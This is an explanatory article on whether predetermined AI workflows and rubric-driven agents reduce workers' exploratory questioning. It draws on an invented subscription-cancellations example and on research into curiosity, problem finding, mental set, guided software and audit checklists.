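# Predetermined AI Workflows and Exploratory Questioning in Knowledge Work

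## Background: AI workflows, knowledge work and the argument about lost questions

Knowledge work, such as accounting, consulting, research or software development, mainly produces analysis, judgement, design or text. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a paper on how people learn to use generative AI in the workplace, describes it as complex, non-routine labour that needs tailored problem-solving and a high level of expertise. Employers now run a growing part of this work through large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Often someone else has already written the request, put the steps in order and decided what the output should look like, and the worker supplies this month's data and reads the result.

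This kind of arrangement is a predetermined workflow, a sequence of AI and human steps whose question, order and output someone fixed before the particular case arrived. It is somewhat at odds with the description of knowledge work as non-routine, and critics of such workflows start from that mismatch. They worry that people who rely on a fixed workflow stop asking exploratory questions, which can change the task itself and not only how to complete it, and so miss important things.

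### Workflows and agents

Workflow software is older than LLMs. For years, trained employees at companies have connected ready-made blocks on a screen so that, for example, an incoming invoice triggers a check and then a payment. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many workflow platforms now include blocks that use an LLM to draft replies to customers' emails, summarise messages or route them to the right employee. An event or a schedule typically starts the workflow, which then runs unattended.

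*Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for software developers written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang for the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, LLMs and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, the LLM directs its own process and picks its own tools. One of the simpler workflows in the guide is a chain, in which each call to the model works on the output of the last. A chain might write an outline, check it against set criteria, and then write the document. Another is routing, in which a model sorts incoming items into types and sends each type down its own path. Customer queries, for example, might be sorted into general questions, refund requests and technical support.

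The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. The line between the two is blurry. For example, Anthropic classifies a pattern as a workflow even when a central LLM chooses the subtasks and assigns them to other LLMs. Others use the terms even more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

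### The question, the steps and the stopping point

Anthropic's distinction is mainly about who chooses the steps. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) draw a broader one in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, which reports on a global bank's trial of ten agent platforms. They rank kinds of automation by how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task is left undecided until the system is running. For the argument about lost questions, it helps to separate three things a designer or user can fix in advance: the question, the steps and when work stops.

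An agent can choose its own steps while the user fixes the goal and the criteria for judging the result. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of its agent service, describes this arrangement. The user describes the end result and supplies a rubric, a list of criteria for judging it. In the worked example, the user wants a discounted cash flow model of Costco, an estimate of the retailer's value based on forecasts of its future cash flows. The criteria include revenue data from the last five fiscal years and projections for at least five more. The agent begins at once and decides how to proceed. A separate grader scores each draft against the criteria, and the agent revises until the draft passes or the rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most).

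The grader can report a failure if the rubric does not apply to the work, for example because it contradicts the description. But the loop does not test whether the client needed a cash flow valuation of Costco unless the user thinks to add a criterion for that.

Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, describes a research agent that works in much the same way. An employee asks it to look into remote-work tools that engineering teams are adopting and to check whether any correlate with the firm's own productivity figures. The agent splits the job into an outside search and a database query, runs both, refines them and writes up the result. It has a lot of freedom over method, but in the example it never asks what decision the correlation is for, or whether a correlation could support that decision.

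None of this is inherent in agents. Schluntz and Zhang note that an agent may start with a discussion with the user and may return later for information or judgement, and either exchange could reopen the question. They also write that the agent plans and works independently "once the task is clear", so the outcome depends on how the task became clear and to whom.

| Way of working | Question | Steps | Stopping point |
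|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled workflow | Builder sets it in advance | Builder sets them in advance | The last step |
| Agent with a rubric | User sets it at the start | Agent chooses | Rubric met, or rounds used up |
| Agent that consults the user | User can revise it along the way | Agent chooses | Task done, or a pause for human review |
| Open conversation with an LLM | User can change it at every turn | User and model, turn by turn | User decides |

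*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best technical evidence of how common the most rigid arrangement is. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had systems in live or pilot use. Sixteen of them ran structured workflows, although the industry calls these systems agents. In one system, which handles insurance approvals for clinicians, the sequence is always a coverage lookup, then a review of medical necessity, then a search for risks. The model completes each subtask on its own, but the objectives are fixed. Only one team let its system explore without constraint, and it did so in a sealed test environment.

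The teams gave sensible reasons for this. They wanted reliable systems whose work human experts could check. In a companion survey, 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Pan and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as fixed rates of prevalence. They found many of their interviewees through professional contacts and collected the data between April and November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Still, Ali and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most of the enterprise deployments they had observed were workflows with some adaptive steps. They also think buyers should look for the minimum autonomy that reliably does the job, which suggests that fixed workflows will not disappear just because agents get better.

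Usage data from the AI companies is broader and less precise. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that about 20% of messages from ChatGPT Enterprise customers went through Custom GPTs or Projects, versions of the chatbot that store instructions and files for repeated tasks. Weekly users of these tools had risen about 19-fold during the year, and the bank BBVA was regularly using more than 4,000 Custom GPTs. These figures are a loose proxy for the use of predetermined workflows, since a worker can have an open-ended conversation inside a Project.

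Delegation to agents is also growing, and it can fix the question early in a different way. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared how people produce blog posts and articles in different products built on its model Claude. The median conversation had 13 rounds in chat and in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. In Claude Code, an agent built for programmers, the median session had one human prompt. Thirteen rounds give a writer many chances to notice that the post should be about something else, but the counts don't show whether writers use them, because they don't distinguish a change of subject from a request for a shorter second paragraph.

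### An invented example: the cancellations report

Suppose a company sells a subscription for $50 a month. Every month an analyst runs an AI workflow over the messages customers send when they cancel. The workflow assigns each message one of six reasons: price, missing features, a move to a competitor, poor support, too little use, or closure of the customer's business. It then drafts an offer based on that reason. Customers filed under "price" get 20% off.

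In a normal month, 300 customers cancel and the workflow files about 90 of them under "price". In June, 400 cancel and 190 go under "price". A billing fault has charged the extra 100 customers twice. They complain that they are paying too much, that the bill is absurd, and that the service is not worth $100. The workflow files them under "price" because none of the six reasons covers a billing fault and "price" is the closest.

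The conscientious analyst checks a sample of 40 messages against the definitions of the six reasons and finds that almost all were sorted correctly. The offers are polite and go out on time, and some customers accept. The fault then charges those customers twice at the discounted rate, so they pay $80 for a $50 service.

This is a misframed case, in which the workflow is set the wrong question and answers it correctly. An ordinary error, such as filing complaints about rude staff under "price", would have shown up in the analyst's sample. Checking labels against definitions does not expose the billing fault, because the labels are right. Someone would have to ask a question that the workflow does not contain, such as why complaints about price doubled in a month when the price did not change.

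The analyst might have missed the fault even without the workflow. Reading 400 messages by hand is tedious, and a tired person filling in the same six columns of a spreadsheet could easily have typed "price" a hundred times. The workflow did harm only if an analyst working without it would have been more likely to ask. A more autonomous agent with access to the billing records might find the double charges, but if its rubric covered only sorted messages and suitable offers, it could also meet every criterion without finding them.

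### The argument in five premises

Several writers have made parts of the case against predetermined workflows. The reconstruction below joins those parts into one argument so that each can be assessed against the evidence separately.

1. A predetermined workflow settles the question before the worker meets the case.
2. Workers rely on the workflow in cases where they should question or overrule it.
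3. While they rely on it, they ask fewer or narrower questions.
4. Asking less weakens their later wish or ability to ask.
5. The lost questions are worth more than the workflow saves, and nothing else supplies them.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for a scheduled workflow, but somebody chose the question, and that person may be the worker. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig et al., 2026) describes a common view of AI-assisted work in which people contribute mainly by specifying objectives, planning, combining outputs and judging what the model provides. On that view, AI leaves people with more of the framing to do. An analyst who built the cancellations workflow herself and revises the six reasons every quarter has not lost the question in the way a new hire who inherits the workflow has.

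The claim that workers over-rely on AI is separate from the claim that AI workflows reduce questioning, although writers often conflate the two. *Does GenAI Impose a Creativity Tax?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that over-reliance on AI may discourage employees from offering their own know-how and ideas. Microsoft Research draws a related contrast between AI as an assistant, which finishes tasks faster, and AI as a tool for thought, which might point out tensions between sources or ask the user probing questions. Both descriptions are plausible, but a worker could also accept a workflow's output uncritically and use the time saved to ask better questions about something else. That worker would be over-relying on AI, yet the total amount of inquiry might not fall.

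The fourth premise is that a momentary loss becomes a lasting one. A person could lose the skill of asking questions, the inclination to ask them, or both. The neuroscientist Ilya Monosov (2026) addresses inclination in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, which treats asking a question as a choice that weighs a quick reduction in uncertainty against effort, delayed reward and the value of leaving the question open. Repeated exposure to fast, easy answers may shift those weights and make long inquiries seem less attractive. Monosov presents this as a theory for later studies to test. The argument can hold without it, because in the cancellations example a single month of inattention does the damage, even if the analyst's curiosity has fully recovered by July.

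Most of the weight falls on the last premise. Choudary and Van Alstyne (2025), in the Communications of the ACM essay *As Answers Get Cheaper Questions Grow Dearer*, argue that when AI makes answers abundant, value moves to the ability to frame the question. That may well be right about questions in general, but it does not follow that any particular workflow costs more than it saves. A rough condition for a net loss is

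m × d × L > S

where m is the share of runs that are misframed, d is the fall in the chance that anyone notices, L is the cost of not noticing, and S is what the workflow saves per run. Say the cancellations workflow saves $800 of the analyst's time each month, one month in twelve is misframed, and missing the problem costs $30,000. The workflow then loses money only if it lowers the chance of someone noticing by more than 32 percentage points. If the billing team would have found the fault within days, d is close to zero and the analyst's missing question cost very little. With a loss of $300,000, a fall of just over three points would be enough.

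A randomised experiment is the most direct way to test whether using AI makes people over-rely on it or ask fewer questions. People are assigned at random to work with or without the tool, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the tool caused the difference. Researchers often report this difference as a standardised effect size, written d or g (this d is unrelated to the one above). It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, and an effect of 0.5 means that about 69% do, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

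## What exploratory questioning is

To test whether AI makes people ask fewer exploratory questions, researchers must first decide which questions count. Exploratory questions are those that can change the task itself, so a rough test is whether any plausible answer would make the asker rewrite the task description.

In the cancellations example, asking why price complaints doubled is exploratory because the answer could change the analyst's task. If the billing fault is the cause, her job is to get customers refunds. She might also wonder whether "your bill is absurd" belongs under "price" or "poor support", but that question is not exploratory, because she would go on sorting messages into six reasons whatever the answer.

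Researchers have studied parts of exploratory questioning as curiosity (why people want to know something), problem finding (how they notice or formulate a problem), and problem framing (what they decide the problem is about).

### Curiosity and the information gap

Psychologists do not agree on what curiosity is. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) adopts the definition "a drive state for information", partly because an observer often can't tell whether someone seeks information for its own sake or for some gain. The distinction matters little here, because an analyst who asks about the doubling only because her bonus depends on it is still engaged in exploratory questioning.

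In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne sorted curiosity along two dimensions. The first runs from perceptual curiosity, which draws animals and people towards new sights and sounds and fades with exposure, to epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge that Berlyne thought was mainly human. The second runs from specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, to diversive curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation. Monkeys show specific curiosity when they work at a mechanical puzzle with no food on offer, and rats show diversive curiosity when they wander into unfamiliar parts of a maze with no task to do.

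Neither specific nor diversive curiosity guarantees an exploratory question. An analyst with strong specific curiosity might spend a day on eleven messages that fit two categories and never question the categories. A colleague might open the billing records out of boredom and find the double charges.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) argued that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in their knowledge, and most later work builds on this account. An analyst who sees a complete table of six reasons may feel no such gap, however much she doesn't know. Kidd and Hayden explain the theory by analogy with hunger: a little information whets the appetite, and enough satisfies it. They also describe a trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which people were most curious about an answer when they had some idea of it but lacked confidence,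 and least curious when they had no clue or felt sure. Some paid to see answers that they could have had for free after the session.

An instant, fluent and complete answer could cut inquiry short by taking a person from half-sure to sure before they think of another question. Mishra and Henriksen (2025), in *The Curiosity Paradox*, argue that this happens to students who use generative AI. They distinguish deprivation curiosity, an urge that an answer relieves, from discovery curiosity, the enjoyment of exploring, and they think AI caters to the first at the expense of the second. They base this argument on earlier research and did not test it with an experiment.

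Loewenstein's theory also allows for the opposite outcome. If an answer contains something the reader can't explain, such as a jump from 90 price complaints to 190, it may be the small dose of information that makes people want more. Loewenstein also describes curiosity as intense but transient, so a fast answer might keep someone asking questions they would have dropped during a two-day wait for the data team. Much depends on whether the reader can see what the answer leaves unexplained.

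The more important limit of the information-gap account here is that it explains little about where questions come from. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) define curiosity as the desire to answer specific questions that capture attention, which assumes that the person already has a question.

### Problem finding and the art students

The psychologist Jacob Getzels distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. People facing a presented problem know at the start what the problem is, which method to use and what a good solution looks like, while people facing a discovered problem know none of these. Most work falls between the two.

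*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 report of the best-known study of this difference, which Csikszentmihalyi ran with Getzels at an art school. They asked 31 male students, one at a time, to choose from 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat. Each student arranged his chosen objects on a second table and drew for as long as he liked, while an observer took notes and photographs. Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made them.

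The researchers scored six kinds of behaviour, three before the student began to draw and three after. The table gives the correlation of each with the judges' ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Behaviour | Originality | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects handled before drawing | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Unusualness of the objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Close inspection of objects, or experiments with them, before drawing | 0.58 | 0.34 |
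| Share of the session that passed before the final structure appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Changes of paper, medium or objects while drawing | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Departures from the arrangement on the table | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Students who explored more tended to make drawings that the judges found more original, and the link between exploration and technical skill was weaker throughout. But these are correlations among 31 people, and Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warn against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. An imaginative student might do both. The judges also agreed only modestly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the originality ratings was 0.31 for a single judge and 0.69 for the five combined.

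The study supports exploring at the start and departing from the given arrangement better than it supports the popular lesson of leaving the structure open as long as possible. In his introduction to the 2014 volume, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that the experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. But the closest measure in the 1971 data, how late the final structure appeared, had almost no relationship with originality (0.08) or overall value (0.09).

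Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found the problem finders far more successful as artists. Of the 11 who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art. But after 18 years, some of the most promising fine artists had gone into real estate or teaching, and one was a plumbing contractor. In the wider project, women had outscored men on creativity tests at the school, yet none of them was known professionally as an artist. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that success depended on the response of other people in the field as well as on a person's own creativity. The same probably holds in an office, where an analyst who suspects a billing fault needs somebody to take her seriously.

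Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found a positive overall correlation between problem finding and creativity. *A Meta‐Analysis of the Relationship between Curiosity and Creativity* (Schutte and Malouff, 2019) found a correlation of 0.41 across 10 studies. These correlations don't show whether getting employees to look for problems would improve their work.

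Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize for work on decision making, doubted that problem finding was anything special. His program BACON could rediscover scientific laws from data, and he took this as evidence that creativity is ordinary problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied in 1988 that the programmers had chosen the data because they knew it contained a regularity, and so had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. The dispute is partly about terminology, because Simon broadened "problem solving" to include finding new problems. Either way, someone had to choose the data and the question before BACON could start, as the builder of a predetermined workflow does for the people who run it.

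### Problem framing and the slow elevator

Simon also drew a distinction that most work on framing uses. Sabbah and Li (2025) recount in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* that in 1973 he divided problems into well-structured ones and ill-structured ones, a category for all the rest. A puzzle is well structured, while a design problem or a dilemma is ill structured because its starting point, its goal and the steps between are not fully specified, so it has several possible solutions and it is uncertain which rules apply.

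The same material can pose a well-structured or an ill-structured problem. Sorting June's 400 messages into six reasons is a fairly well-structured problem, while using them to find out why customers are leaving is an ill-structured one. A problem frame states what the problem is about, and the choice of frame determines which of these jobs the analyst has.

The slow-elevator problem is a standard example of reframing. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, describe a building where employees complain that the elevators are too slow, but running them faster would be unsafe. The designers are stuck as long as they treat elevator speed as the problem, but if they treat the frustration of waiting as the problem, they can improve the waiting area. Shin and colleagues stress that this differs from rephrasing the same problem as "Employees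 need quicker elevators."

Donald Schön, whose work shaped how design researchers think about framing, saw framing as a reflective practice in which designers make sense of a situation as they work. They keep redefining the problem, and the solutions they try change their understanding of it. On this view, framing continues during the work, which makes it awkward to hand over to whoever builds the workflow.

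The design researcher Kees Dorst drew a more orderly process from case studies. Shin and colleagues set it out in nine steps, listed below with invented details for the elevator.

1. Identify the apparent problem and the solutions that have failed. The elevators are slow, and nobody can safely speed them up.
2. Work out what makes the problem hard. Here speed conflicts with safety.
3. Study the people already involved and how they see things, such as the employees and the building manager.
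4. Widen the circle to people who might become involved, perhaps visitors or the café next door.
5. Look for underlying themes, such as boredom or fear of being late.
6. Explore ways to approach those themes, which produces new frames.
7. Check that a frame could lead to useful solutions. "Waiting is dull" suggests seats, a screen or a mirror.
8. Assess whether those solutions are feasible.
9. Look for opportunities beyond the original problem. The lobby might become a good place to meet.

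A clever new way of framing a problem can still be wrong. If the elevators are slow because a part is failing, a mirror in the lobby will reduce complaints, but people will still be late for meetings. People also skip most of these steps even when AI doesn't encourage them to. Sabbah and Li point to limits on how much information a person can process, and to organisations' habit of choosing a solution before exploring the problem.

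### Neighbouring activities

Suppose an AI workflow responds to complaints about an elevator by recommending a faster motor. An engineer who checks that the motor fits the shaft and that the quoted price is current is verifying the answer. An engineer who thinks critically about it may also ask whether the recorded waiting times support the recommendation. Both can do this well and still assume that the problem is the elevator's speed. Critical thinking starts to become exploratory questioning only when the engineer questions an assumption behind the task itself, such as the assumption that people are complaining because the elevator is slow.

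Idea generation can also take the problem as given, as when a team lists thirty ways to make an elevator faster. Still, finding problems and generating ideas draw on overlapping abilities. Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) found that scores on verbal tasks measuring divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and original ideas, accounted for between 40% and 58% of the differences between people in problem finding. That link is strong, but someone could still be good at one and poor at the other.

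Prompting skill is the ability to word a request so that a model returns what the user wants. A skilled prompter could get an excellent specification for the wrong motor. A person can also question how a problem is framed without writing a prompt, for example by standing in the lobby and listening to people's complaints.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the analyst asks a chatbot forty questions about the discount offers, such as which subject line works best, whether 15% would be enough, and how to word the offer in Spanish. However engaged she may be, none of these questions is exploratory, because no answer to them would make her doubt that the customers need an offer. If she then asks how many customers stayed after accepting the discount, that question might be exploratory, because a strangely low number could make her wonder what is wrong. Longer conversations give people more chances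 to ask such questions, but people may not ask them.

A checklist item that reads "what else could this be?" is harder to classify, because someone wrote it in advance and it is the same every month. It still counts as exploratory questioning if the analyst looks for an answer, because the answer could change the task. The definition does not require her to have thought of the question herself. A fixed sequence can therefore contain exploratory questions, which critics of predetermined workflows have to accept. Shin and colleagues built Dorst's nine steps into a series of LLM prompts, although this did not improve designers' frames in their experiment. A completed checklist is weak evidence of exploration, however, because the analyst may type "nothing else" within two seconds every month without looking for an answer.

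Finally, a worker who accepts the workflow for eleven months and correctly challenges it once, in June, is engaging in exploratory questioning. If June is the only misframed month, no other challenge would have found a fault. Her question would have been equally exploratory if the complaints had turned out to come from a rival's price cut. If a question had to be right to count as exploratory, nobody could classify it until it was answered. But a single success is weak evidence of her skill or habits, since she may simply be a customer who was billed twice. A colleague who challenged the frame every month would also have caught the fault, but only by carrying out eleven fruitless investigations as well, a small instance of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

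### Ways to measure it

Studies are hard to compare because researchers use at least 13 terms for problem finding and divide it into two to seven steps, according to Sabbah and Li. Measures of problem finding fall into a few types.

Counting questions is the easiest way to measure exploratory questioning, since chat logs record them. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, list related measures of curiosity, including information-seeking actions, time spent exploring, gaze and pupil dilation. A raw count would rank the analyst who asked forty questions about discounts far above the worker who asked one good question in June. Researchers can correct for this by sorting questions by type, but then they need to know what the asker thought the task was, which logs seldom show. Logs also miss the questions people ask colleagues or work through in their heads.

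Judges can instead rate the frames that people produce. Shin and colleagues gave each of 280 people with design experience one of three design problems, then had 15 participants with high expertise rate the resulting frames for novelty and usefulness. This is a more direct measure, because it captures what people thought the problem was. But a judge usually can't tell from reading a frame whether it is true. "The billing system is charging people twice" is not a novel frame, and it is useful only if it is true. Ratings of worth are also less consistent than scores of behaviour. In the art-school study, two raters' scores of the students' recorded behaviour correlated at 0.82 to 0.98, far higher than the judges' ratings of originality did.

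A third family of measures covers the spread of options that people consider, either by counting the categories their ideas fall into or by using software to compare the ideas' meanings. Someone who proposed twenty very different motors would score well despite assuming that the problem is speed, while someone who considered only the waiting area would score badly. Individual scores can also hide a lack of variety across a team, because ten analysts who use the same workflow might each consider the same wide range of options.

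A more direct test would plant a misframed case. Researchers could give people a batch of cancellation messages caused by a billing fault, randomly assign each person to work with or without the workflow, and compare how many in each group notice the fault. The difference would roughly estimate d, the fall in the chance of noticing, in the condition for a net loss. People who know they are in an experiment may look for a trick, so participants would need to be doing something close to their normal job. A billing fault also favours anyone who has worked in billing, so researchers would need to use several different faults.

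## What fixed procedures did to inquiry before generative AI

Office workers followed fixed procedures long before LLMs existed, so decades of research bear on the first premise, that a predetermined workflow determines the question before the worker sees the case. Much of the older research supports a weaker claim, that people who follow set steps may stop looking beyond them. Fixed steps don't have to determine the question, since a doctor who takes every patient's history in the same order can still conclude that the patient came in about the wrong symptom. Experiments with auditors come closest to testing whether people who follow set steps also misjudge what kind of problem they have.

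### Sticking to a learned method

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three jars, A, B and C. For example, with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). After several problems like this, Luchins gave people one that also had a shortcut. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, the long method still works, but A + C is simpler. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), people who had never practised the long method saw the shortcut immediately, while those who had tended to keep using the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or mental set.

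Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested whether more practice strengthens the effect, which Luchins had denied. They randomly assigned 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 problems that required the long method. Each student then received two problems solvable by either method, one solvable only by the shortcut, and two more solvable by either.

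| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the one that needed the shortcut | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

One practice problem made most students miss the shortcut at first, but they recovered quickly once the long method failed. After 40 practice problems, more than half couldn't solve the problem that needed the shortcut, although it was the easiest kind in the experiment. Each group had only about 13 students, and those who practised most also spent the longest at the screen. Crooks and McNeil doubt that fatigue explains the result, because students solved the fortieth practice problem faster than the first.

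Of the 81 students, 79 got both of the first two test problems right. A supervisor who checked only their answers would have seen nothing wrong until the method stopped working, much as the analyst found nothing wrong in the sample of 40 cancellation messages. But the goal in the water-jar task is always to measure out a given amount, so the experiment shows people overlooking a better method and doesn't test whether they would overlook a better question.

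Mental set can also be fairly easy to break. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the shortcut. In *Einstellung defused*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn found that the effect weakened when people worked with real jars of water. Crooks and McNeil also cite studies in which practising one strategy freed people's attention to notice new features of a problem or devise new strategies. They looked for this benefit among the students who had practised most and didn't find it, but the extra practice took at most half an hour. Somebody who has used a method for years might be better at spotting when it doesn't fit.

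### Software that guides its users

Luchins's participants had to remember the method they used, but software can handle part of a method for its users. Christof van Nimwegen and his colleagues at Utrecht University studied how this affects people's planning.

*Does context sensitivity in the interface help?* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004) reports an experiment in which 30 people worked on a puzzle about moving coloured balls between boxes, with rules about which balls could travel together. The guided version greyed out any button that would break a rule, while the unguided version kept every button active and showed an error message after an illegal move. The groups did not differ significantly in time or number of steps, but the unguided group scored higher on a test of the rules afterwards (7.3 out of 8, against 6.4).

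Fourteen of the participants came back eight months later. Those who had worked without guidance took an average of 432 seconds to solve the puzzle for the first time, against 778 for the guided group, and they solved almost three times as many rounds of a related puzzle. The differences are large, but each group had only seven people. Everyone also used the unguided version of the original puzzle on their return, so the guided group had to cope with an unfamiliar interface. Van Nimwegen and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study.

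In *Performance in a planning task*, Van Nimwegen and Burgos (2005) studied something closer to office work. They asked 43 people to schedule conference speakers, each of whom needed a certain amount of time, a large enough room and sometimes a projector. In the guided version, clicking on a speaker turned every permissible slot green. A green slot met that speaker's requirements, but a careless early choice could still leave no suitable slot for a later speaker.

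People who saw green slots showing where a speaker could go made 4.27 unnecessary moves on average, compared with 2.46 for those who didn't. They also started sooner, after about 15 seconds instead of 20. Perhaps seeing the options so easily made them think less about which one to choose. Whether participants generally enjoyed hard thinking made no detectable difference. Everyone finished the schedules, and the total time did not differ significantly, so a conference organiser might not have noticed the extra moves or minded them.

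Telling people to think carefully may help less when an interface guides them. *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2005) describes another puzzle experiment, in which half of the 32 students were told to work as fast as possible and half to think hard and plan carefully. The advice to plan reduced wasted moves among students using the unguided version but had no detectable effect among those using the guided one. Each combination of instruction and version had only eight students, and the evidence that the advice worked differently in the two versions was borderline. If the result holds in offices, reminding staff to think critically about a workflow's output may do little. Luchins's warning was more effective, but the experimenter gave it in the middle of the task, and his participants had no visual guidance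 like the green slots.

Guidance has also helped people in other experiments. Van Nimwegen and colleagues cite Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman, who found that a problem became easier as more of its rules were displayed, and Jill Larkin, who found that showing people the steps they had already completed helped them resume after an interruption. They also warn that their own puzzle results can't be expected to generalise to realistic tasks. Like the water-jar studies, all this work holds the goal constant, so nobody in the scheduling experiment had any reason to ask whether the conference needed so many speakers.

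### Audit checklists and missed fraud

In some audits, the goal itself can be wrong. An auditor who starts by asking whether a company has applied the accounting rules correctly may need to ask whether its managers are lying.

In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) asked 69 auditors to rate the risk of fraud in a case and then plan the audit. The case was drawn from a fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Some auditors had a standard checklist of risk factors for rating the risk, and some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests, for planning the audit. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it, even though the case was a fraud. Those with the standard programme planned less effective tests, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated,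 and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

This is close to planting a misframed case, and it is the best of the older evidence for the first premise, because the checklist seems to have affected what the auditors thought they were dealing with. It is still only one case, and a fraud that matched the checklist might have made the checklist look good. Suspicion was also only loosely linked to action. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more inclined to bring in a specialist, but they did not plan better tests. A checklist that lowers suspicion may therefore do most of its damage by making auditors less likely to consult a specialist.

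Last year's answers can have a similar effect. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, an experiment with audit staff replicated an earlier finding that auditors judge a client's risks less accurately when their workpapers already contain material from the year before. Regulators worry that auditors miss changes in a client's risks, and the cancellations analyst made the same kind of mistake in June.

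Other aids prepared in advance seem to work better than checklists. *Fraud Risk Assessment* summarises two experiments by Bierstaker, Hanes-Downey, Rose and Thibodeau, who compared a traditional checklist with a one-page story about a real fraud. The story led to better risk assessments, and one of the four largest accounting firms changed its fraud training as a result. A story is just as fixed as a checklist, but it shows how the parts of a fraud fit together. The problem with checklists may therefore be their format more than their being written in advance.

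Checklists also work very well for some tasks. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams handle simulated emergencies, some with a checklist and some from memory. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one. A checklist helps in a cardiac arrest because the steps are known but people forget them under pressure. Fraud is different, partly because a fraudster may have read the checklist and planned around it.

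### Long-term users and the theory of technology dominance

Auditors may work for years with software that has a checklist built in. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, studied auditors at three major international firms whose software gave different amounts of help with decisions. They asked the auditors to list, without the software, the main business risks facing clients in an industry they knew. As Dowling and colleagues had predicted, auditors whose usual software gave little help listed more of the relevant risks than those whose software gave more.

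Here the effect extends to the questions a person can think of, since an auditor who can't name a risk is unlikely to ask about it. But three firms also differ in hiring, training and clients, and any of these differences might explain the gap. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) overstates the finding by citing it as evidence that auditors who had used restrictive software were unable to perform audit tasks, a much greater failing than listing fewer risks from memory.

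Sutton and Arnold have a broader theory in view. In 1998 they proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain when professionals rely on software that gives expert advice, and what this does to them. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, set out its three phases:

1. **Reliance.** Novices rely on the system because they have little else to go on. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, they know the system well and its reasoning resembles their own.
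2. **Short-term effects.** When a system assumes more expertise than its user has, the risk of a poor decision goes up. When the two match, relying on the system improves decisions.
3. **Long-term effects.** Continued use erodes the user's skill, and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the profession.

The extended version also covers restrictive systems, which leave users little choice over how to proceed. It claims that the more tightly a system guides novices, the more they concentrate on completing the task and the less they draw on any deeper understanding of it. An experiment by Poh Sun Seow fits this claim. Novices who had to explore on their own found more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on the system, according to Seethamraju and Hecimovic's *AI Use in Auditing*.

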